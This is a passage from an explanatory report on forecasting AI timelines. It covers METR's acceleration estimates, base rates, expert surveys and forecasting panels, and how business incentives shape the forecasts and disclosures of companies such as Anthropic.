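Capability depends on effective compute, whose growth on a logarithmic scale is the sum of growth in training compute and in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose training compute grows 5-fold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) and efficiency grows 10-fold (1 order of magnitude), for a total of 1.7. Doubling the pace means 3.4 orders of magnitude a year. If training compute still grows by only 0.7, efficiency has to grow by 2.7, which is 2.7 times its old rate. Cotra estimates this multiple at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

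Efficiency gains in turn depend on labor and experiment compute. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, so research output is the square root of their product. If experiment compute grows no faster than before, the labor uplift must be the square of the speed-up in efficiency gains. A speed-up of 2 to 3 times therefore requires a labor uplift of 4 to 9 times.

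Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. In the growth law, for A to keep growing twice as fast as before, R must also grow about twice as fast. Staff numbers aren't growing twice as fast, so AI's uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new rate of progress. Cotra thinks the uplift needed after several months is about tenfold. She stresses that ten times the staff wouldn't have the same effect, because ten people accomplish less than one person working ten times as fast.

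The result is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, and Cotra finds the agreement surprising. Both numbers are very uncertain, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. The uplift before the last step is 2.8 to 5.2 if labor accounts for two thirds of research output instead of half, and 8 to 27 if it accounts for one third. Using METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers has an even larger effect, since the same steps then give an uplift of only about 3, close to what Kokotajlo assumed in August.

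METR's estimate counts against the strictest view of compute bottlenecks. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labor could only double research output at a fixed amount of experiment compute, so it couldn't make efficiency grow 2.7 times as fast. If most of the acceleration comes from AI, labor and compute must be better substitutes than that, at least for now. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

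### The November forecasts

Lifland and colleagues combined METR's two judgements into an estimate that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which is almost exactly what taking 80 percent of the extra 0.9 gives. In their August forecasts, even the most aggressive set of simulations, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November 2026. Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold this year, according to Mowshowitz.

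Within a week of METR's report, the AI Futures Project published new dates for a SAR by several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported labor uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's own data on how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
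| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, if software progress alone can sustain an explosion | 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration now | February 2027 |

Most of these methods simply extrapolate, with no further feedback, so their dates should be too late if AI keeps speeding up research. The uplift method relies on self-reports, which could make its date too early. All the forecasters concluded that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of one before 2029 at only 50%.

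The last method runs the August model many times, discards every simulation that doesn't match METR's estimate and takes the median of the rest. This is a legitimate way to update a model, but it needs more care than the other methods because fewer than 4 percent of Kokotajlo's simulations had an acceleration as large as METR's estimate. Those simulations have extreme parameters, such as AI that already has the research taste of a median researcher. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the dates moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the rise in most of the simulations that matched METR's estimate.

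Filtering also treats the measurement as correct. Suppose a forecaster gave a 1.7-fold acceleration a 4 percent chance beforehand, and that an assessment like METR's would report one 80 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. After the report, the probability is

(0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25 percent

These error rates are invented, and someone who trusts METR's redacted evidence would choose more favorable ones. Still, a result that was very unlikely under a model should raise doubts about both the model and the measurement. Lifland and colleagues examined why their model had been wrong, but called the analysis preliminary and reached no firm conclusion.

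Naam also compares the AI 2027 scenario with companies' internal work. At 80 percent success, the scenario's time horizons are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 114 times as long as Google's. An AI that still fails at many half-day tasks seems far from replacing a research staff. But his data come from OpenAI and Google, while METR studied Anthropic, which has published much less about its internal tasks. AI could also speed up research a lot without working alone for long if people gave it many short tasks and checked the results.

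A different objection is that the current acceleration may not be self-reinforcing. According to dprkay, METR's chart shows AECI rising about 29 points a year, or roughly 14 in six months. If uplift went from 4 in April to 12 in October, as Anthropic's staff reported, it grew about 8 percent per point. That is well below the 15 percent that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* requires, even with self-reports that are probably too high. The comparison is crude, because the two surveys used different methods and the 15 percent is itself a rough estimate. But it suggests that progress could stay at around twice its old pace for a while, rather than keep accelerating, and then slow when compute growth slows.

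METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and AI's judgement about what to investigate may be improving more slowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow from broad capabilities because a feedback loop could accelerate AI research without accelerating much else. That would bring the SAR forward by more than it would bring forward transformative AI.

Some of these claims can soon be tested. Half of the simulations that passed the 1.7-fold filter have a SAR by February 2027, and most of the simpler methods give dates before the end of that year. If AI-driven acceleration is compounding, the next assessment should find a pace well above 2. A pace still near 2 in mid-2027 would suggest that AI's uplift is growing only just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the research.

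## Using base rates, surveys and forecasting panels

The accuracy of a trend line or growth model depends on its account of how AI improves. Forecasters can do without such an account by looking at how long comparable projects have taken, or by collecting predicted dates from people who study AI or have good forecasting records.

### Seventy years without success

A base rate is how often events of a given kind happen. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimates a base rate for AGI, which he defines as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person and at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI. He asks what probability that person should assign to AGI being built by a later date.

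The simplest answer is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and starts by assuming that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n years without success, the chance for the next year is 1/(n + 2). At the start of 2020, n was 64, and the rule gave a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. But it would have given a 50 percent chance in the first year of research and 91 percent in the first ten years, which is far too optimistic for such an ambitious project. With monthly trials, the ten-year figure would be 99 percent.

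Davidson's version lets the forecaster choose the first-year chance, p:

chance in the next year = 1 / (n + 1/p)

Setting p to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson's central value is 1/300. At the start of 2026, n was 70, so the chance for the next year was 1/370, or about 0.27 percent. For the next ten years, multiply the yearly chances of failure:

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

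If the chance of achieving AGI in the first year of research was 1/300, AGI had an even chance of taking more than 299 years, so its absence after 70 is not very surprising. Those 70 years of failure lower the estimated yearly chance only from 0.33 to 0.27 percent, which gives a 2.6 percent chance of success over the next ten years.

| First-year chance p | Start date | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years |
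|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1956 | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| 1/300 | 1956 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/100 | 1956 | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| 1/100 | 2000 | 0.79% | 7.4% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1956 | 1.4% | 12% |

The start date determines how many failures count. Davidson considers starting in 2000, which might suit someone who thinks AGI was out of reach until researchers could afford about as much computing power as a brain. The choice matters little when p is small, because 1/p is then much larger than n.

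Davidson estimates p partly from 11 major scientific and technological advances, which took a median of 75 years to complete. That median alone would put p at about 1/76, but the list leaves out projects that failed. He also considers technologies that transformed work and society, and settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100. He calls all his arguments for this range fairly weak.

Besides treating each calendar year as a trial, Davidson defines a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total work of AI researchers, or in the compute used for the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so each year contains more trials. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4 percent with calendar years to 8 percent with researchers' work and 15 percent with compute. After weighting the different versions, he puts the chance at 8 percent by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18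 percent, and 20 percent by 2100.

The method deliberately ignores how capable AI already is. In 2021, Davidson thought this made its near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Today the same omission probably makes them too low. To include the missing evidence, multiply the odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if AGI will arrive within ten years than if it won't. With p at 1/300, the old odds are 10 to 369. Suppose AI as capable as today's is 50 times as probable if AGI is that close than if it isn't. The new odds are then 500 to 369, a probability of 58 percent. A ratio of 5 would give 12 percent, and a ratio of 500 would give 93 percent. Moving p across Davidson's whole range changes the odds only about sixfold, so two people who read the direct evidence differently will disagree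 far more than two who choose different values of p.

### The acceleration of economic growth

Economic history provides a much broader base rate. World output now grows about 3 percent a year, but for most of history it grew by well under 1 percent. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that growth used to feed on itself, since more people had more ideas and better ideas let the world support more people. In a simple version of this argument, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

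growth rate = g × (output ÷ today's output)^b

Here g is today's growth rate. If b is above zero, output becomes infinite after 1/(b × g) years. At 3 percent growth, that takes 67 years if b is 0.5 and 33 years if b is 1. Real output can't become infinite, but the calculation suggests that growth far above today's rate would fit the long-run pattern, and AI is an obvious possible cause. In 2020, David Roodman fitted a model of this kind, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years. In the fitted model, output becomes infinite around the middle of this century.

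Ben Garfinkel, a critic of the argument, pointed out the same year that figures for output before modern times are largely guesswork. They fit a smooth acceleration, but also a few separate jumps, such as the start of farming and the industrial revolution, with fairly steady growth in between. A few jumps provide little evidence about when the next one will come.

Another problem for the argument is that world growth has slowed since the 1960s. Richer people now tend to have fewer children, so higher output no longer produces a larger population and more ideas. Defenders of the argument reply that AI would restore the feedback, since a richer world can buy more chips and the chips can do research. This is plausible, but it assumes AI that can replace researchers, and the forecaster is trying to predict when that AI will arrive. Economic history can make explosive growth seem less outlandish,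 but forecasters can't use it to work out when that growth will start.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the group looked up everyone who had published at six leading venues in 2022 and reached about 18,500 working email addresses. It offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent. By October 2025 it had not published the results of the 2024 survey, so its latest published answers were from 2023, before the first reasoning models.

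Each respondent gives three points on a probability distribution, such as the years by which an event has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) fits a smooth curve to each person's points, then averages everyone's probabilities for each year. The 2023 average gives high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. It gives full automation of labor (FAOL) a 10 percent chance by 2037 and a 50 percent chance by 2116. In the 2022 survey, the 50 percent dates were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL.

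When AI Impacts asked how many years it would take for FAOL to reach a 50 percent chance, the median answer was 70. The mean was about 784,000 because a few people gave enormous numbers, so averaging the years would be useless. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) takes the median probability for each year rather than the mean, and combines the HLMI and FAOL answers. This gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. Adamczewski is quite unsure whether the median is better than the mean. Respondents disagree widely either way. For 2048, a quarter of them gave less than 1 percent and another quarter gave more than 60 percent.

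A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by how a question is worded. To test for one, AI Impacts randomly asked half the respondents how likely an event was by certain years, and the other half when it would reach certain probabilities. For HLMI, people asked about a date 20 years away gave a median chance of 30 percent, while those asked when the chance would reach 50 percent gave a median of 20 years. In the averaged curves, the 50 percent date is 34 years away with the first wording and 17 with the second. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift is still probably real, because both surveys used both wordings and even the later of the two 2023 dates was earlier than the combined 2022 date.

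### Why tasks and occupations get different dates

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is harder to explain. The median for FAOL has been more than 60 years later than the median for HLMI in all three surveys with published results. Yet an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. The gap appears in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting or averaging.

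| Median answer in 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

AI Impacts randomly assigned people to one of the two questions, and at least 774 people answered each, so differences between the groups probably don't explain the 69-year gap. Both questions include an instruction to consider what is feasible and ignore adoption, so slow adoption explains the gap only if many people ignored that instruction. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, but respondents would have to think such a disruption very likely for this to account for the gap.

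The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable, so they had just pictured a very hard case. Someone asked about "every task" has no such prompt and may think of typical tasks. Grace and colleagues mention the order as a possible cause but don't know what accounts for the gap. Asking some people about FAOL without the preceding questions would be a simple test.

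Until someone runs it, neither median is a good measure of what AI researchers believe, and many of them may have had no settled view before the survey. Changes in the answers to the same question over time are more informative, but they are erratic too. The HLMI median moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years the next year. Over the same periods, the FAOL median moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. Researchers also know more about AI than about forecasting. 80,000 Hours points out that in 2022 they didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027.

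The low response rate is probably a smaller problem than the wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so the survey's content didn't drive many away. Researchers with over 1,000 citations took part 69 percent as often as the average, and women 66 percent as often. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI sooner, so a complete response might have moved the forecast date slightly earlier. But AI Impacts could only compare characteristics it could look up, which didn't include researchers' opinions of AI timelines.

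A self-selected group can give very different answers. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median date of 2030 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) among people who chose to take part in its 2025 forecasting survey, although they used an easier definition that covers only cognitive tasks.

### Tournaments, panels and open crowds

Surveys of this kind pay people the same whether they think hard or guess. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on this with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran for four months in 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and half were experts. They worked in teams and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

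Hadshar reports when superforecasters and experts expected a single AI system to be able to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems and learn an Atari game. The median was 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. The Metaculus median at the time was 2040 for a very similar question, which replaced the Atari game with assembling a model Ferrari. The medians therefore differed by up to 20 years between groups.

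The participants also contradicted themselves. In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked for the chance by 2070 of "transformative AI", which they defined as world output growing by more than 15 percent in a year. They separately asked for the chance of such growth by 2100, without mentioning AI. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second probability can't be lower than the first. Yet the experts gave 16 percent by 2070 and 10 percent by 2100, and those who specialized in AI gave 15 and 5 percent. The superforecasters gave 3.8 and 3 percent, so most of them evidently put little weight on the growth-history argument.

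The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people about once a month. The panel includes 339 experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy, 60 superforecasters, and 1,400 members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Experts earn about $167 per survey and superforecasters half that. The panel also offers prizes for accuracy, under scoring rules that reward people for giving their true beliefs. Many questions concern definite events, such as whether AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. The median expert gave this a 60 percent chance.

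In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median year if this happens is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because these dates assume that it happens, the unconditional medians are later. For experts, an overall chance of 50 percent corresponds to 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5 percent, in the conditional forecast. That falls between their conditional median of 2050 and their 75th percentile of 2065, so their unconditional median is roughly 2057. The definition of AGI is also demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

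Repeated surveys of the same people can separate a change of mind from a change in who answers. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average LEAP expert came to expect a slightly larger impact from AI by 2040. Many individual forecasts moved further, in both directions. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15 percent raised their forecast by more than one level on a ten-level scale and 11 percent lowered it by as much.

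Metaculus users forecast mostly for points and reputation. Their median date for general AI is November 2030, but this refers to a narrower set of tests than LEAP's definition. Samotsvety, a small team of proven forecasters, estimated in January 2023 that there was a 31 percent chance that, by 2030, AI could pass a hard Turing test against a top-5-percent human who has access to experts.

| Group | Main reward | Event | Median |
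|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | $50 for taking part | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | $50 for taking part | FAOL | 2116 |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Incentives for accuracy and persuasion | One system passes four tests | 2046 (experts), 2060 (superforecasters) |
| LEAP, 2026 | Payment and accuracy prizes | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
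| Metaculus, 2026 | Points and reputation | One system passes the "general AI" tests | 2030 |

### Copying, missing answers and distant deadlines

A large crowd can be accurate because its members' errors cancel out, but this works only if the errors are fairly independent. If N forecasters are equally good and the correlation between their errors is r, then

error of the average ÷ error of one forecaster = √(r + (1 − r)/N)

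If 1,900 forecasters made independent errors, the typical error of their average forecast would be about 2 percent of one forecaster's. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, it would be 71 percent, and adding more forecasters would hardly reduce it.

Forecasters' errors are probably far from independent. Metaculus users can see the crowd's forecast and move towards it, which is called herding. The tournament's teams cited Cotra's dates, Metaculus and the AI Impacts survey in their explanations. One team also quoted a summary by Karnofsky that included Davidson's 8 percent by 2036, so the base-rate method had already influenced some of the forecasters whose judgement might seem to confirm it. Direct persuasion had less effect than might be expected, since superforecasters and experts still disagreed more about AI than about any other topic.

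Panelists may make more of the same mistakes if many of them consult the same few AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reports on a benchmark of forecasting questions, gives them good reason to consult such models.

Expert panels also lose people at every stage. LEAP's organizers drew up a list of 1,640 people in the AI industry, and 57 of them completed at least one survey. Employees of top AI laboratories made up 18 percent of all invited experts but only 8 percent of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14 percent of those invited and 28 percent of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the underrepresented groups and found that the results hardly changed, so imbalances in the characteristics they measured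 probably had little effect. But reweighting assumes that the laboratory employees who answered think like those who didn't, which may be wrong if the busiest employees know the most and are less likely to answer.

A prize for a forecast about 2050 is a weak incentive today, but the hardest problem is deciding who was right, because by then people may not agree on whether AGI exists. The tournament asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and LEAP uses a majority vote of its own panel. Both methods give a definite answer, but forecasters have to predict other people's opinions as well as AI progress.

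Votes of this kind are also easy to misreport. LEAP asked for the chance that panelists in 2030 would pick each of three scenarios as the best match for AI progress, and the average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23 percent. *Introducing LEAP* reported this as a 23 percent chance of a world in which AI independently develops new cures for cancer and outcompetes any human software engineer. But "rapid" could be the best match even if AI did only some of those things. The institute corrected its wording after a reader objected.

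LEAP also asks about events a few months or years away, partly to learn whether people who answer those questions well have different long-run views. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well on questions about 2025 as those who expected it later. This early result suggests that short-run accuracy may not help much in choosing between long-run forecasts.

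## Reading company forecasts and investment in light of business incentives

Few employees of the leading AI companies answer expert surveys, but the companies publish their own predictions. Their staff can see unreleased models and internal research data that outside panels cannot. The companies also sell AI, raise money to build it and answer to regulators. A forecaster has to judge how much a company's prediction reflects what its staff know and how much it reflects the company's interests.

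### Product plans and long-run forecasts

A product plan and a long-run forecast answer different questions, even when the same executive gives both.

| | Product plan | Long-run forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | The next few quarters | Years or decades |
| Quantity | Revenue, users, cost and reliability | The most capable AI that exists, released or not |
| Cost of expecting too much | Idle chips and unsold products | Premature policies and lost credibility |
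| Cost of expecting too little | Customers lost to competitors | No preparation for a dangerous capability |
| What the public sees | Launches, prices and revenue, but few technical details | Ideally, definitions, data and probabilities that others can check |

Reliability matters much more to the product plan. A customer-service system that mishandles one call in ten may be impossible to sell, but a model that finds an important new proof in one attempt out of ten would be a major advance, because a checker can discard the nine failures.

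Sales growth can slow while capability improves faster. *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter, 45 percent more than in the second. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so quarterly growth fell from nearly 150 percent to 45 percent. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. Yet METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before during that time.

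Launches are also a poor guide to progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that it does not plan to release. If a company finishes a model in March but holds it until September because of a failed safety test or a shortage of chips, a chart of public models shows six months of stagnation and then a jump. Brinsa considers the day when most of a company's employees could first use the model a more useful date. A high price can also mislead, since a company may charge more to ration scarce chips even if the model is cheap to run.

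Moving compute from research to customers distorts both kinds of record. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips for research and 40 percent for customers, then switches to 40 percent for research and 60 percent for customers. It can serve 50 percent more demand, so revenue may jump, but it has a third less compute for developing the next model.

Long-run forecasts can also mislead businesses. A company that signs chip contracts expecting an Automated Coder in 2027 may have to pay for them in 2028 without the revenue it expected. Outsiders can be misled too, if they assume that companies will act as a forecast describes. The AI 2027 scenario depends on at least one company devoting most of its resources to AI for internal use. FutureSearch, which co-wrote the scenario's timelines forecast, doubted that many would. Its review six months later, copied in Longterm Wiki's *AI 2027, 6 Months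 Later*, found only Anthropic focusing heavily on speeding up its own research, while OpenAI had moved towards consumer products such as a video app and shopping features. That contrast has since weakened. OpenAI now runs about three agent workdays for every human research day, and a company can sell a coding agent to customers while using it to speed up its own research.

### Reasons to overstate and understate progress

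Investors pay more for a company that seems close to transformative AI, researchers want to work there, and customers sign long contracts with a supplier they expect to stay ahead. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or building AI that improves AI. The company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. It would have difficulty selling shares on that plan if it described the goal as decades away.

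Other audiences give a company reasons to sound less advanced. Regulators may restrict a system that its developer calls dangerous, and a court may later ask what the developer knew. A company's own safety policy may also set a threshold that the company would rather not cross. Sarma and colleagues expect competition and possible regulatory or reputational consequences to make AI laboratories reluctant to share measures of how far AI has automated their research.

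Both pressures affect an S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it offers shares to the public. Investors can sue over misleading statements and omissions, so companies err on the side of listing risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger, which it mentions only briefly. Both accounts can be right, since lawyers want every risk listed and people selling shares don't want to dwell on it. A listed risk is therefore weak evidence that the company thinks the event is likely.

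Warnings aren't always against a company's interest either. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic won't slow down alone, so the call required little sacrifice from the company. Warning that a technology is dangerously powerful also advertises its power.

### Anthropic's "powerful AI" by early 2027

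In March 2025, alongside its recommendations for US AI policy, Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. In an earlier essay, Amodei had described such AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, and able to work alone on tasks that take weeks. He said millions of copies could run at 10 to 100 times human speed.

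In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt found that the prediction was stronger in some statements than in others. In his essay, Amodei wrote only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and might take much longer. Anthropic's submission to the government was similarly cautious about the date, but the company's blog post about the submission changed "could" to "we expect". In the submission, Anthropic also wrote that the technology "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant about a 50 percent chance by early 2027.

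To make the prediction gradable, he inferred three abilities that powerful AI should have:

- It can advance AI research with almost no human help, at least about as fast as people would.
- It can do virtually all the remote scientific work of most single companies or laboratories in most relevant fields.
- It can do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though perhaps not all at once.

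Greenblatt would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously lacked these abilities at the start of July 2027. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6 percent, mainly because that would require much faster progress than METR's time horizons and other trends implied. He also expected delays between automating engineering and automating everything else.

Anthropic had published almost no intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. He compressed the sequence of events in AI 2027 to about 60 percent of its length.

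| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Company engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8-fold | Tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3-fold | Tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5-fold | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Full automation | Virtually all research engineering |

He himself expected a 1.75-fold speed-up and nearly day-long tasks by the end of 2026.

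The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's staff reported a 4-fold speed-up in April and a 12-fold one in October, ahead of this timeline, though such self-reports are probably too high. Task length is far behind the timeline. In October, OpenAI's agents completed less than half of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Greenblatt suggested estimating task length inside a company by halving METR's 50 percent horizon. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is a working week, so this gives about 20 hours, longer than he expected but far short of many months. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI couldn't yet do major work on the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life".

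The December milestone therefore looks unachievable, and Anthropic will probably miss the July deadline too. Most of the AI Futures Project's November methods put a Superhuman AI Researcher in the second half of 2027 or later, and Greenblatt considers powerful AI more capable than that. He had planned to raise his estimate from 6 percent to perhaps 15 percent if AI matched the June milestones. AI matched only the speed-up, according to self-reports, but METR's evidence of acceleration also exceeded his expectations, so an estimate between 6 and 15 percent seems reasonable.

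If Anthropic really meant that its forecast had a 50 percent chance of coming true, a miss would be only modest evidence against its judgement. Greenblatt gave a miss a 94 percent chance, so a miss would favor his forecast over Anthropic's by a factor of 1.9. Success would favor Anthropic's forecast over his by a factor of more than eight.

Amodei's other well-known prediction shows the danger of forecasting a quantity that is easy to state. In March 2025 he expected AI to write 90 percent of code within three to six months. Greenblatt thinks this didn't happen in time, but he considers the share of code written by AI a poor measure. Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of only 20 to 40 percent when AI was probably already writing most of their committed code.

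OpenAI presented its March 2028 date for automated AI research as an internal goal, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company might be "quite wrong" about such dates. Managers often set goals they expect to miss, so a goal implies a lower probability of success by the stated date than a median forecast does.

### What Anthropic disclosed about acceleration in August 2026

Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra explains that the company crosses this threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic therefore has a reason to prefer speedup estimates below 2x.

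On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering the period to 15 July. Brinsa reports that, in the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic as being "less confident in this assessment" than before.

METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

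The wording differs more than the numbers do. If the true acceleration has a median of 1.97 and the same proportional uncertainty as METR's later benchmark estimate, whose 95 percent interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, the chance that it exceeds 2 is about 46 percent. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower this chance somewhat, but a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" would hardly guess that the question was so close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

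Readers can't properly check METR's broader assessment of acceleration either, because Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, the information a forecaster would most want. According to METR, Anthropic did this to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

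A company protecting trade secrets would redact much the same material as one hiding bad news, so the redactions alone are weak evidence of motive. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions, including its criticism of the August wording, which counts against deliberate concealment. Whatever the motive, the delay mattered, because METR published its review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the period covered by the risk report. If progress had doubled in speed, those 16 weeks would equal over seven months at the old rate.

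Cotra reports that by early November, Anthropic was telling investors in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This wording is closer to the private August text than to the public one. Securities law may explain some of the change, since omitting a known risk from an S-1 could be expensive, but the models had also improved since July.

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't see the unredacted assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Whether it has depends partly on how one reads the policy. A strict reader could require AI's own contribution to be twofold, and the AI Futures Project estimates it at only about 1.7-fold. Cotra requires only that total progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause.

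### What money reveals about beliefs

Sarma and colleagues regard capital investment as useful evidence because it reflects informed bets by people who can lose money. But an investment shows only that the buyer expects a sufficient return, and AI can provide one without transforming the economy. If an investment returns N in an ordinary future and T in a transformative one, the lowest probability of transformation that justifies it is

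break-even probability = (cost − N) ÷ (T − N)

Suppose a data center costs $100 million and returns $90 million in an ordinary future or $300 million in a transformative one, both at today's value. The investment breaks even if the transformative future has a probability of 10 ÷ 210, or about 5 percent. If the ordinary return is instead $110 million, the data center is worth building even for a company certain that transformative AI will never arrive.

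Anthropic's finances are compatible with either kind of belief. Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at about $800 billion, nearly 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. But if revenue doubled every year, cumulative revenue would reach $800 billion in about three years, and if it grew 45 percent a quarter, that would take less than two. Revenue must also cover other costs, so the commitments show that Anthropic expects rapid growth for several years, but not that it expects AI to replace its researchers. The company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, so it isn't relying on a distant breakthrough to pay its current bills.

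A cloud company may also build data centers because it fears it would otherwise lose customers to competitors, even if it thinks the industry as a whole is overbuilding. Someone may buy shares in an AI developer only because they expect to sell them at a higher price next year.

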